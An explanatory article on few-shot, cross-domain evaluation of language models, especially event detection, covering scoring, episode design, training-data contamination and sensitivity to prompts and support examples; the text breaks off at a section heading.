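# Testing language models on new domains with few labelled examples: what the results can and cannot show

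## What is a few-shot, cross-domain evaluation?

A few-shot, cross-domain evaluation tests how well a language system performs on a kind of text, or a set of categories, for which it has only a handful of labelled examples. "Few-shot" refers to the small number of examples, or shots, per category. "Cross-domain" refers to the move from one kind of text to another, such as from news to medical records. Developers run these tests because labels are expensive. A hospital or security team that wants software to sort its documents can rarely pay specialists to label thousands of them, so it needs to know whether a system can learn the task from five or ten examples.

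Researchers have tested models this way on many language tasks. Event detection suits this kind of evaluation particularly well because its labels require expert annotators and testers can withhold some event categories from training and introduce them later.

### Event detection

Event detection is the task of finding the words, called triggers, that signal an event in a text and assigning each one an event type. *Few-shot Event Detection* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Cash-strapped Vivendi wants to sell Universal Studios". The system should mark "sell" as the trigger and label it TransferOwnership.

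*DiCoRe* (Parekh, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) follows the definition of an event as something that happens or a change of state. Triggers are often verbs, but they can also be nouns. In the sentence "There should not be any demonstration in times of war", the word "demonstration" triggers a Demonstrate event and "war" triggers an Attack event, even though the sentence reports no actual demonstration. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trigger can also consist of several words ("blew up") or have a gap in the middle ("set ... off").

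An event schema lists and defines the event types labelled in a dataset. ACE05, a collection of news and broadcast text that much of the field's work relies on, has 33 types. MAVEN, which comes from Wikipedia, has 168, and the cybersecurity dataset CASIE has five. Any word that doesn't signal one of the schema's types gets the label "N.A.", even if it signals an event that the schema leaves out. The same word in the same sentence can therefore be a trigger under one schema and N.A. under another. Even well-known datasets have few labelled examples of some types. *Meta-Learning with Dynamic-Memory-Based Prototypical Network for Few-Shot Event Detection* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a quarter of the types in ACE05 have fewer than 20 instances.

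To score a system, testers compare its triggers with those of the human annotators. Suppose the annotators marked 10 triggers in a document. The system marks 8, and 6 of those match the annotators' in both word and type. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of the true triggers that the system found, 6/10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

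F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two when they are far apart. A system that marks every word in the document gets perfect recall but a very low F1, because its precision is very low.

Most papers report two F1 scores. Trigger identification requires only the right word, while trigger classification also requires the right type. If one of the system's two errors above had the right word but the wrong type, its identification F1 is 0.78 and its classification F1 is still 0.67.

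### The steps of an evaluation

Take a team that has plenty of labelled news and wants to detect events in cybersecurity reports.

1. **Source data.** The team trains a system on the labelled news. It removes from these labels any event type that it plans to use for testing adaptation; these are the held-out event types. A team that uses a general-purpose language model may skip this step, in which case the only prior training is whatever the model's developer gave it.
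2. **Target set.** Annotators label a quantity of cybersecurity text. Everything they label is the target set, and the remaining steps all draw on it.
3. **Support set.** The team picks K examples of each event type for the system to learn from. It can put them in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged (in-context learning), or use them to adjust the weights (fine-tuning). With eight types and K = 5, the support set holds 40 examples.
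4. **Development set.** The team may set aside some further labelled examples for choosing among prompts, settings or methods.
5. **Test items.** The system labels the rest of the target set without access to the answers, and the team computes the score.

Ma and colleagues did roughly this. They split each dataset's event types and sentences into non-overlapping source and target parts, then drew 2, 5 or 10 support examples per type and tested on a much larger set. They repeated the draw ten times and reported the average F1 and its spread.

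Researchers disagree about step 4. In *FLEX*, a benchmark for few-shot language tasks, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) give systems no development examples for the tasks under test, arguing that few-shot methods are meant for situations where extra labels are costly. Ma and colleagues accepted the principle but kept one or two development examples per type, because choosing settings without them was infeasible across so many experiments. With a support set of five examples per type, two development examples add 40% more labels, so the result is for seven labelled examples per type.

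### Episodes

Much few-shot research replaces the single target set with many small tasks, called episodes. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, an early and influential source for the method, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) build each episode in two draws. They first draw a few labels, such as cats and dogs. They then draw a few labelled examples of each as the support set, along with a batch of other cats and dogs to classify. They repeat this with new labels for the next episode. A task with N labels and K labelled examples of each is called "N-way K-shot", and the final score is an average over episodes. Deng and colleagues applied this design to event detection. Their system trains on episodes made from event types such as Marry and is tested on episodes made from types that were not in its training data, such as Divorce.

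The score depends heavily on N. Random guessing gets 1/N of the answers right on average, which is 20% in a five-way task and 5% in a twenty-way task. Vinyals and colleagues tested a crude method that compares the raw pixels of handwritten characters. With one example of each character, it scored 41.7% on five characters and 26.7% on twenty. *HCL-TAT* (2022) reports the same tendency in event detection, where F1 generally fell with more types per episode and rose with more examples of each type. A five-way F1 therefore doesn't show how well a model would perform on all 168 event types in MAVEN.

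The original design also suits event detection badly because most words don't signal an event. *Extensively Matching for Few-shot Learning Event Detection* (2020) therefore adds a "NULL" class to each episode, which makes the task N+1-way. *Honey or Poison?* (2021) moves further from the small balanced task. It takes one event type at a time, draws K instances as support and tests on all the other instances.

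Ma and colleagues rejected episodes for their own study. They argued that test items drawn evenly across types don't look much like real text, that episodes usually omit sentences without events, and that each episode contains far fewer types than the schema a working system would have to handle. These differences may make systems look better than they are, which is a strong objection for anyone who wants to predict performance in use. But each episode draws different examples and a different mix of types, so a tester can see how much the score varies, which a fixed target set with one support set can't show.

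FLEX also uses episodes but makes them less uniform. When it tests new categories, each episode has five to ten of them, and the number of examples is drawn independently for each category, from one to five, so some categories have more than others. It uses 90 test episodes for each dataset and setting, while earlier work used anywhere from one to 1,000. A large number of episodes can give a false impression of breadth because the episodes reuse the same material. For example, a thousand episodes might all be drawn from the same ten event types in one news archive.

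### Four kinds of transfer

Bragg and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "generalises to new data". They use "meta-training" for the training that prepares a system for few-shot work. It comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text.

| Kind of transfer | What is new at the test | Example from Bragg and colleagues | Counterpart in event detection |
|---|---|---|---|
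| Class | The categories, within the same dataset | HuffPost news headlines, with some topics kept back for testing | From Marry to Divorce |
| Domain | The kind of text, with the same categories | Judging whether one sentence follows from another, first in general text and then in science text | Attack events, first in newswire and then in forum posts |
| Task | The task itself | Sorting questions by type, after meta-training on other tasks | A question-answering model turned to event detection |
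| Pretraining | The whole test, since there is no meta-training | A pretrained model tested directly | A general-purpose model prompted with a schema |

Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at another. Bragg and colleagues ran their own model, UniFew, on the same few-shot tests with and without meta-training. Meta-training raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on class transfer, 8.1 on task transfer and 14.4 on domain transfer.

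In event detection, tests called "cross-domain" often change both the kind of text and the event types. A system that moves from ACE05 to CASIE goes from news with 33 event types to cybersecurity text with five different ones. If it does badly, a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the unfamiliar text or the unfamiliar event types caused the problem.

Results also depend on the source data. Parekh and colleagues trained an existing system, DEGREE, on either ACE05 or MAVEN, then tested each version on the five of six datasets it had not trained on. The ACE05 version averaged a trigger-classification F1 of 11.0, and the MAVEN version averaged 25.0. Some of the gap arises because the two versions were tested on slightly different sets of five. Parekh and colleagues' own method, which uses no source data, averaged 27.4 on the ACE05 version's test sets and 31.7 on the MAVEN version's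 when run on Llama 3 70B. Most of the gap probably comes from the training data, so a claim that DEGREE "transfers" means little unless it names the source dataset.

### What a claim of generalisation covers

A developer who says that a system "generalises in the wild" is claiming that it will perform well on new items, new event types and new domains, and with other support sets it could have been given. A test includes only a sample of each, and these samples can differ enormously in size.

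Unseen questions are the most familiar case. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions, but not other kinds of question. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because estimates of generalised accuracy have to allow for chance in which questions the test contains.

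Scores also vary with the examples drawn for the support set. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a plain classifier on two examples per type from ACE05, its F1 averaged 33.3 over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so a single draw could easily have given 29 or 38.

Testers can compute F1 in two ways to reveal differences between event types. Micro-F1 pools all the mentions, so common types dominate, while macro-F1 averages the F1 of each type, so rare types count equally. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3 8B, given no examples, scored 36.1 micro-F1 and 24.1 macro-F1 on MAVEN, so it was evidently much worse on many of the rarer types.

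A method's score can differ widely between domains. Parekh and colleagues tested one method on 250 items from each of their six datasets, using GPT-4o, a model since superseded. Its trigger-classification F1 was 54.9 on ACE05 and 16.7 on CASIE. When they scored only whether the system had named the right event types, ignoring which words it marked, the figures were 56.6 and 58.8. CASIE has only five event types, which makes naming them easier, but its low score on the stricter measure came from the system choosing different trigger words from the annotators, a problem that testing on more ACE05 items would not have revealed.

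The general principle comes from generalisability theory, a branch of measurement theory long established in language testing. The theory treats each source of variation as a separate "facet" and estimates how much of the variance in scores belongs to it (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). A larger sample of one facet does not make up for a small sample of another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this to benchmarks on which language models act as judges. When judges differ over which systems they favour, the resulting error can be reduced only by adding judges, not by adding test items. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of AI agents built on 54 models, differences between tasks within a benchmark made up about 33% of the variance in scores, and differences between benchmarks another 26%. Adding tasks from the same benchmark would average out the differences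 between tasks but not those between benchmarks.

A small invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. A developer gives a system five support examples for each of eight held-out event types, all from cybersecurity news. The system then faces 120 test mentions, 15 of each type, and gets the word and the type right for 72 of them. The developer reports a score of 60% and says that the system generalises to new events in new domains. (The 60% is a simple share of the true mentions, not an F1, so it takes no account of false alarms.)

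With 120 test items, the confidence interval (the range of uncertainty around a score) would still extend several points on either side. The test covers only eight event types, and it uses one support set and one domain, so nobody can estimate from it how much scores would vary with other support sets or domains. Testing another thousand mentions from the same cybersecurity news would make the score more precise, but only for these eight types, these 40 examples and this domain.

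## Are the held-out event types really new to the model?

The developer in that example described the eight held-out event types as new. If a classifier has learned only from the labelled source data, anyone can check this by searching that data. If no trigger there is labelled RansomAttack, whatever the classifier gets right about ransom attacks must come from the support set or from their resemblance to the types it was trained on.

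Many systems now start from a language model pretrained on much of the web, so holding out an event type gives much less assurance that it is new to the model. Removing RansomAttack from the source data doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining data almost certainly included news stories about ransomware, and may have included the dataset itself if its creators put it online.

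| Possible earlier exposure | Example for RansomAttack | Classifier trained only on source data | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text about the concept | News stories about ransomware | Only if the source text has some | Almost certain |
| The schema's definition | Published annotation guidelines | No | Possible |
| Labelled examples of the type | The dataset's public training file | No | Possible |
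| The test items with their labels | The dataset's public test file | No | Possible |

A model trained on the test items may recall the answers, so its score is poor evidence of generalisation. Labelled examples of the event type in the pretraining data are a smaller problem, but they make the description "K-shot" false. A model with 500 labelled ransom attacks in its pretraining data and five in its prompt isn't learning the type from five examples. Ordinary text about ransomware is harder to judge, because it gives the model an advantage over the classifier, but one the model will keep when a security team uses it.

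### Ways of holding out event types

Testers can split the types of one schema into two groups, or they can train on one dataset and test on another after removing the types that the two share. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate and Extract*, did both. Their task was event argument extraction, in which the system already has the trigger and the event type and must find the participants, such as who got a job and where. They used two document collections, RAMS and WikiEvents, to build three tests:

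- **RAMS2RAMS** splits the RAMS event types into seen and unseen types.
- **Wiki2Wiki** does the same with WikiEvents.
- **RAMS2Wiki** trains on RAMS and tests on WikiEvents, minus any WikiEvents type that also appears in RAMS.

Splitting one schema keeps the kind of text and the annotation style constant, so a drop in the score is easier to attribute to the new types. But schemas tend to group their types into families. For example, this study includes the type "personnel.startposition", for starting a job. A random split could put it in the source data and the type for leaving a job in the test data, even though the two share much of their vocabulary and most of their participants.

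A split can also bias the classifier against the held-out types, because source sentences may contain events of those types. If a team deletes the label RansomAttack but keeps the sentences, the triggers for ransom attacks are labelled N.A., and the classifier learns to ignore them. The team can drop those sentences, but this leaves less source data.

Using two datasets is closer to what most developers face, since the text and the schema change together. But someone has to decide which event types overlap, and the two schemas may use different names for the same type.

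Even when seen and unseen event types don't overlap, they may share roles, such as "place". Zhang and colleagues allowed this and scored shared and unshared roles separately. Familiar roles weren't always easier. In Wiki2Wiki, Bart-Gen, an existing system they used for comparison, had an F1 of 48.1 on shared roles and 32.7 on new ones, but in RAMS2Wiki it did better on new roles (33.5) than on shared ones (24.7). Roles differ in difficulty, and annotators of different datasets may apply the same role name differently.

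Zhang and colleagues' method also shows how much a language model can have learned about an "unseen" type. They have a model write its own training documents for each unseen type, given only the type's name and roles. When they gave "personnel.startposition" to off-the-shelf models for comparison, one produced a short story about a Stanford graduate who moves to New York and starts work as a data scientist. The model could do this only because it had already learned a good deal about what starting a job involves. These types are unseen only in the sense that the system has no human-labelled examples of them.

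### Old concepts under new names

A held-out event type can have a new name but closely match a type in the source data. Zhang and colleagues mention two types, "inspect people organization" and "physical investigate inspect". The first is mainly about examining people or organisations, and the second is mainly about physical observation with the senses or instruments. Language models often failed to distinguish the two when writing documents for them. If a split put one in the source data and the other in the test, the classifier would have trained on many examples of nearly the same concept, and the test would mostly measure whether it could draw a fine distinction.

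*GoLLIE* (2023), which presents a model trained to follow annotation guidelines, sorts test labels into seen and unseen according to their meaning. The label COUNTRY wasn't in the training data, but the researchers counted it as seen because a label for geopolitical entities was. They counted all five CASIE event types as unseen, including PhishingAttack and RansomAttack. That reasonably describes the labelled training data, but it doesn't apply to the underlying language model, since phishing is a common subject on the web.

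A familiar label name can also mislead. *GoLLIE* points out that the guidelines for the same label may vary significantly between datasets, so a system can fail on a "seen" type because it learned another dataset's definition.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers have studied label overlap most directly in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and assigning each a type such as PERSON or MEDICINE. *FAMILIARITY* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) examined five training datasets built automatically with language models or existing databases. OntoNotes, an older hand-labelled dataset, has 18 types, while an automatically built one, NuNER, has about 192,000. With that many types in training, few of the types in a standard test are new to the model. Although researchers had called these tests zero-shot, the overlap with the test types was above 80% in four of the five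 datasets and in places reached 100%.

To find out whether the overlap affected scores, Golde and colleagues trained a GLiNER model on each dataset and tested each model on seven benchmarks. Types that occurred in the training data generally scored higher than types that did not, and each tenfold increase in training mentions of a type went with a gain of roughly 4 to 8 F1 points. LitSet was a partial exception, because models trained on it did better on absent types than on types with fewer than 100 training mentions. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's sparse annotations.

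Counting identical names would miss pairs such as CORPORATION and ORGANIZATION. Golde and colleagues therefore designed a measure, Familiarity, that gives credit for similar names. For each test type, it works as follows:

1. A small language model converts the name of the test type and the name of every training type into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Names with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
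2. The cosine similarity between two embeddings measures how close the names are. Negative values become zero, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
3. Each similarity is repeated once for every mention of that training type, so that common types count more.
4. The similarities are sorted from highest to lowest, and only the top K remain. The researchers set K to 1,000.
5. The result is a weighted average of these, in which the similarity at rank k, written s_k, has weight 1/k:

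Familiarity = Σ (s_k / k) / Σ (1 / k), with k running from 1 to K

The Familiarity of a whole test is the average over its types. In an invented example with K = 3, the test type is "ransom attack". The training data has two mentions of "cyberattack", with a similarity of 0.8, and five of "payment", with a similarity of 0.4. The top three values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which gives (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.13) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.33) ≈ 0.73. With only one mention of "cyberattack", the result would be 0.62.

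| Training dataset | Familiarity | Average F1 on the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| PileNER | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 |

Scores rise with Familiarity across the five datasets, but the datasets also differ in size and quality, so the comparison can't show that Familiarity is the cause. When Golde and colleagues compared types within a dataset, the correlation between Familiarity and F1 was between 0.30 and 0.52, so Familiarity accounts for only about 9% to 27% of the variation in F1 between types.

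A further experiment gives better evidence that similarity between training and test types affects scores. Models trained only on the NuNER types that closely matched one or a few test types had an F1 of 45.8, compared with 28.0 for models trained on the types with the weakest match. Choosing types by their single highest similarity to a test type gave a comparable drop, from 42.5 to 23.7. The PileNER results were less regular. Models trained on the subset meant to be hardest scored about three points higher than those trained on a medium one, but both scored far below models trained on the easiest.

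Familiarity has two limitations for event detection. It compares only the names of types, not how annotators applied them, so it would rate "artist" and "musician" as close even if two datasets used them very differently. It also doesn't account for pretraining, and a developer who prompts a general-purpose model with a schema has no list of training types to put into the formula.

### Task contamination

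Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tried to detect exposure during pretraining. They distinguish test data contamination, where the training data contains the test items and their labels, from task contamination, where it contains training examples for the task. With either one, a test isn't really zero-shot or few-shot. They studied 12 models on 16 classification datasets. The models, released between 2020 and 2023, range from the original GPT-3 to Vicuna and are now long out of date.

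Li and Flanigan's main test used release dates, since a dataset released after developers collected a model's training data shouldn't be in that data. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, 136 involved a dataset old enough to be in the training data and 56 involved a newer one. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, with or without examples in the prompt.

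Newer datasets might simply be harder, so the researchers removed tasks known to be difficult for language models. They also found no relation between the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each remaining task and the dataset's year of release (R² = 0.001).

Li and Flanigan used three other tests to look for more direct evidence:

- **Training data inspection.** They searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA. Vicuna's data had 33 examples of a task called RTE, and Vicuna did 10.6% better than LLaMA on it. But Alpaca did 24.2% better than LLaMA on another task, CREPE, for which the search found no examples, so gains of this size can have other causes.
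- **Task example extraction.** They asked models to write training examples for each task. GPT-3.5-turbo could do so for 13 of the 16 datasets. The examples didn't have to match real ones, and a capable model may be able to compose an example of a task that it has only seen described.
- **Membership inference.** They used Spider, a dataset in which models turn questions into database queries. They withheld the names of the tables and columns, then counted the queries that matched the dataset exactly anyway. This is strong evidence of exposure, because a model can hardly guess such names. The count had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the task, though Li and Flanigan say that they couldn't determine how much of the accuracy came from contamination.

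They found no sign of contamination in 51 pairs, where the dataset was newer than the training data and the model couldn't produce examples of the task. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of these pairs. On its face, this means these models had almost no few-shot ability on tasks that were really new to them.

The result is weaker than it looks. Excluding pairs in which the model could produce examples removed five, all involving later GPT-3 models, which were among the most capable in the study. Three of the five concerned FOMC, a dataset of US central bank communications. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, so OpenAI may have obtained the data that way, but the models may also have been good at the task. Many of the remaining pairs involved early models such as GPT-J and OPT, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The finding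 therefore applies to that generation of models and doesn't show what current ones can do.

### Evidence since 2025

More recent work supports the link between a dataset's age and contamination. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) applied a detection method called STAMP to seven models and several multilingual datasets. STAMP flagged 67.9% of the combinations of model and language as contaminated for PAWS-X and 45.5% for MGSM, both older datasets, but between 0% and 1.7% for three newer ones. However, detection methods can give different results. On the translation dataset Flores, earlier methods that look for matching text had flagged all seven models, while STAMP flagged only 1.2% of the combinations.

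Contamination doesn't always raise scores. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, repeated the comparison by date on 40 tasks. After the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, scores were not consistently higher on the older ones. An agent based on GPT-5 had an F1 of 61.8 on easy tasks from before its cutoff and 61.6 on later ones. The scores were 38.6 and 31.7 on medium tasks, and 18.2 and 22.5 on hard tasks. Most of these averages have a spread of 9 points or more, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Rediscovering a finding also takes many steps, so having seen the paper may help less than having seen a sentence's label would in a labelling task.

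*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately added translation test items to a model's training data. For Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which they had otherwise left out of the training data, even 100 copies of the test items made almost no difference, and translation quality stayed below 2 on the 0-to-100 BLEU scale. Leaked answers apparently help a model only if it has already learned something about the material.

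The most worrying recent result concerns training material that resembles the test without copying it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, along with all the data from the later stages of training, but still found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Developers usually filter out test items by looking for matching strings of text. None of the filters the researchers tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

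They then tested how such duplicates affect scores. They took MuSR, a set of reasoning problems for which they had found no duplicates in the data, and split it in half. They wrote four reworded versions of each problem in one half and mixed them into 10,000 training examples, which matched their estimate of the natural rate. Three models trained with these duplicates were 10 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the other half than models trained without them. For the Olmo model, part of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

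Training on duplicates of some problems in a benchmark also helped the models with other problems from that benchmark that had no duplicates in the training data. By analogy, a model trained on labelled examples of 20 of ACE05's event types may do better on the other 13 because it has learned the dataset's conventions, such as which words count as triggers and how long triggers tend to be. This work did not test event detection, so the size of any such effect there is unknown. The effect of training on duplicates also varied between benchmarks. Reworded duplicates barely helped on a set of logic puzzles, while duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model had learned something more general.

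*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found the improvement in its title even after its researchers removed text that shared runs of 8 to 13 words with their main benchmarks. Exact copies of benchmark items therefore probably don't explain the improvement, but the results of Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that such a filter would have missed many reworded items.

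### Remedies

Testers can collect and label text that appeared after the model's training data. The model can't have memorised these items, as long as nobody leaks them. But new text doesn't necessarily describe new types of event. A report of last week's ransomware attack, for example, is a new document about an old type of event. These tests also go out of date, because the next model's training data may include them. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks continuously.

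Keeping a test set's items and labels offline prevents developers from collecting them by accident. The protection ends if a tester sends the items to a company's model and the company keeps them, which may have happened with FOMC. Secrecy also doesn't help much if the private items closely resemble public ones. In the MuSR experiment, scores also rose on the half of the benchmark without duplicates.

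**Invented schemas.** A tester can define a type that no existing dataset uses, such as "an organisation publicly reverses a decision that it announced in the past 30 days". The model can't have seen labelled examples of it and has to rely on the definition and the support set, but the ideas in the definition are still familiar. Making them stranger creates another problem, which *GDPevo* (2026) describes in a benchmark for whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks. An agent may just be reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, but if they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows only that there was nothing to learn from them. *GDPevo* therefore spreads simple rules across the training tasks, combines them in new ways in the test, and specifies what should carry over. An event schema could work the same way, but a high score on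 artificial types might not predict performance on the types that users want.

Developers can publish how much their training data overlaps with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. For event types, a developer could report Familiarity or list the closest training types. Reporting doesn't remove the overlap, and a team that builds on another company's model usually can't search that model's pretraining data.

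When testers can't inspect the training data, they can test what the model already knows. Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, did this for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related. They gave models the two names but withheld the sentence. The small model Qwen3-4B still reached an F1 of 50.7 on FS-NYT29, a dataset with many famous people and places, but only 10.6 on FS-TACRED. Chakma and colleagues left FS-NYT29 out of their main experiments because a model could do well on it without reading the text.

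Another way to check for memorisation is to reword the questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewrote about 100 questions from MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, so that they referred to key subjects indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Memorisation could explain the fall, but indirect questions may also be harder for anyone. A tester who renames event types would face the same ambiguity, because an informative name is legitimate help, and losing it could also lower accuracy.

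### When prior exposure does not matter

In practice, a security team that wants to find reports of ransomware attacks benefits if the model already knows what they are. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a general version of this objection to their own work, that developers may no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include all common tasks in the training data. They accept the objection as valid, but answer that developers should then say openly that the test resembles the training data, and that filling in between familiar cases, however well a model does it, may not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones.

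The reply holds for exposure to concepts, so long as the event types a user needs are about as familiar to the model as those in the test. It doesn't hold for exposure to the test items, because the model won't have memorised answers for a user's own documents. Exposure to labelled examples is acceptable if the user adopts the same schema. A company that wants to find ACE05 event types in fresh news is no worse off if the model has already trained on ACE05, although the developer shouldn't describe the result as few-shot.

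The reply fails when users need categories that aren't on the web. A hospital may have its own definition of an avoidable readmission, and a security team may want to track a kind of attack that nobody had described when the model's developers collected their data. A test on familiar types would probably overstate performance in these cases. In the NuNER experiment, F1 fell by about 18 points when the training types were less similar to the test types. This gives a rough sense of how large the difference can be, though the experiment involved small models and names rather than events.

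Whether earlier exposure to an event type matters depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the system finds ransomware attacks in new reports, the concept is already familiar, and a test on recent, unseen reports can support the claim. The claim that the system can learn a new event type from five examples is much broader. To support it, the developer would need to test types that range from familiar to unfamiliar and report their scores separately.

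## How much does the score depend on the chosen examples and prompt?

Even a tester with suitably unfamiliar event types has to pick five examples of each (the support set) and write a prompt, and another tester would make different choices. Some support sets suit a model better than others, so a score from a single draw is partly luck. Developers may also use extra labelled examples to choose their prompt without counting them. Repeating the test with new support sets shows how much the score depends on which examples were drawn, but it can't reveal whether developers used uncounted labels.

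### Chance in the support set

In Ma and colleagues' event detection tests, redrawing the support set changed a fine-tuned classifier's F1 by several points. Scores have varied more for models that learn from examples in the prompt. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023), which covers models now long out of date, reports that changing the prompt format, the examples or the order of multiple-choice options altered performance by 30% on average and by up to 70%.

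In more recent work, the choice of examples still affects scores, at least for small models. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested how well models extract information from documents when given three examples. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B changed with the examples, even between sets drawn by the same method. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, drew five random sets of examples and ran each set five times. Some sets gave clearly better results than a prompt with no examples, while others made the results worse.

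A small set of examples may also miss some categories. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) concerns a task with six categories of citation. Its "three-shot" prompt contains three examples in total, not three of each category, so at least three categories have no example. The researchers also tried six examples, but their test sample was too small to show whether the missing categories had reduced accuracy.

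Researchers used to think that the order of the examples consistently mattered as well. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, argued that earlier studies had mixed up the effect of order with the effects of other random choices. To separate them, they did the following:

1. They fixed all the other choices, such as which examples went into the prompt, tried ten orders and calculated the standard deviation of the scores.
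2. They repeated this with 20 different sets of fixed choices. The average of the 20 standard deviations is the effect of order.
3. They averaged the ten scores within each set of fixed choices. The standard deviation of these 20 averages is the effect of everything else.
4. They subtracted the second effect from the first and divided by the overall standard deviation, which came from 200 runs in which everything varied.

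A result above zero means that order matters more than all the other choices combined. If order contributes 3 points, everything else contributes 5 and the overall figure is 6, the result is (3 − 5) / 6, or about −0.33. Across seven text classification datasets and four models, order was not consistently important, though it mattered more when there were more classes. Order is therefore worth checking for an event schema with dozens of types. The choice of examples mattered less when the prompt contained more of them.

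Order may also matter if the examples include written-out reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples and found that scores on reasoning tasks varied more as the number of examples grew. On other tasks the variation stayed low.

### True and tuned few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers used "few-shot" for quite different setups, some of which rely on labelled examples not counted among the few. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but developers choose the prompt and other settings with a large set of further labelled examples. In true few-shot learning, developers make every choice using only the few examples. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, they make these choices using labels from other tasks or datasets.

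"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" argues that tuned few-shot learning shouldn't be called few-shot, because a team with many extra labels could train on them instead. A system with 40 support examples and 200 development examples should be compared with an ordinary classifier trained on all 240. Even "zero-shot" results can depend on labels. The developers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tuned its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images and reported a 5% gain.

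Perez and colleagues then asked whether developers could choose a good prompt without extra labels. They tried two standard criteria, both of which divide the few examples into parts, called folds, and measure how well the model predicts one fold after learning from others. For a prompt A and F folds:

CV(A) = (1/F) Σ L(A with all folds except k; fold k)

MDL(A) = (1/F) Σ L(A with folds 1 to k − 1; fold k)

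In both, k runs from 1 to F. L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. CV is cross-validation and MDL is minimum description length. With five examples and one per fold, cross-validation predicts each example from the other four. MDL predicts the first from none, the second from one, and so on, up to the fifth from four. Perez and colleagues used the loss rather than accuracy because, with only five examples, many prompts would tie on accuracy. They averaged both criteria over all 120 possible orders of the five examples.

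The main test was LAMA, in which a model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with an average of 12 candidate prompts per relation. The nine models ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

On average, prompts chosen by either criterion scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt. They were better than a random choice, but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice.

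Choosing prompts by cross-validation was also unreliable. For most model sizes, it had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, and about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by roughly 13%. Using up to 40 examples, more computation, or a preference for prompts with steadier results did not consistently improve the choice.

Training settings are also hard to choose with few examples. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two settings: when training stopped and what share of words was hidden from the model during training. On SuperGLUE, a group of eight language tasks, the best combination scored 77.2 on average, and the mean across all combinations was 73.9. The settings chosen by cross-validation averaged 73.0 and those chosen by MDL 73.4, so a random choice would have done about as well. The scores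 from cross-validation and MDL put ADAPET below PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), two older methods that it had apparently overtaken. This comparison is a little unfair to ADAPET, because the PET and iPET scores came from earlier reports that did not use the same selection procedure.

### Why the best of ten prompts looks better than it is

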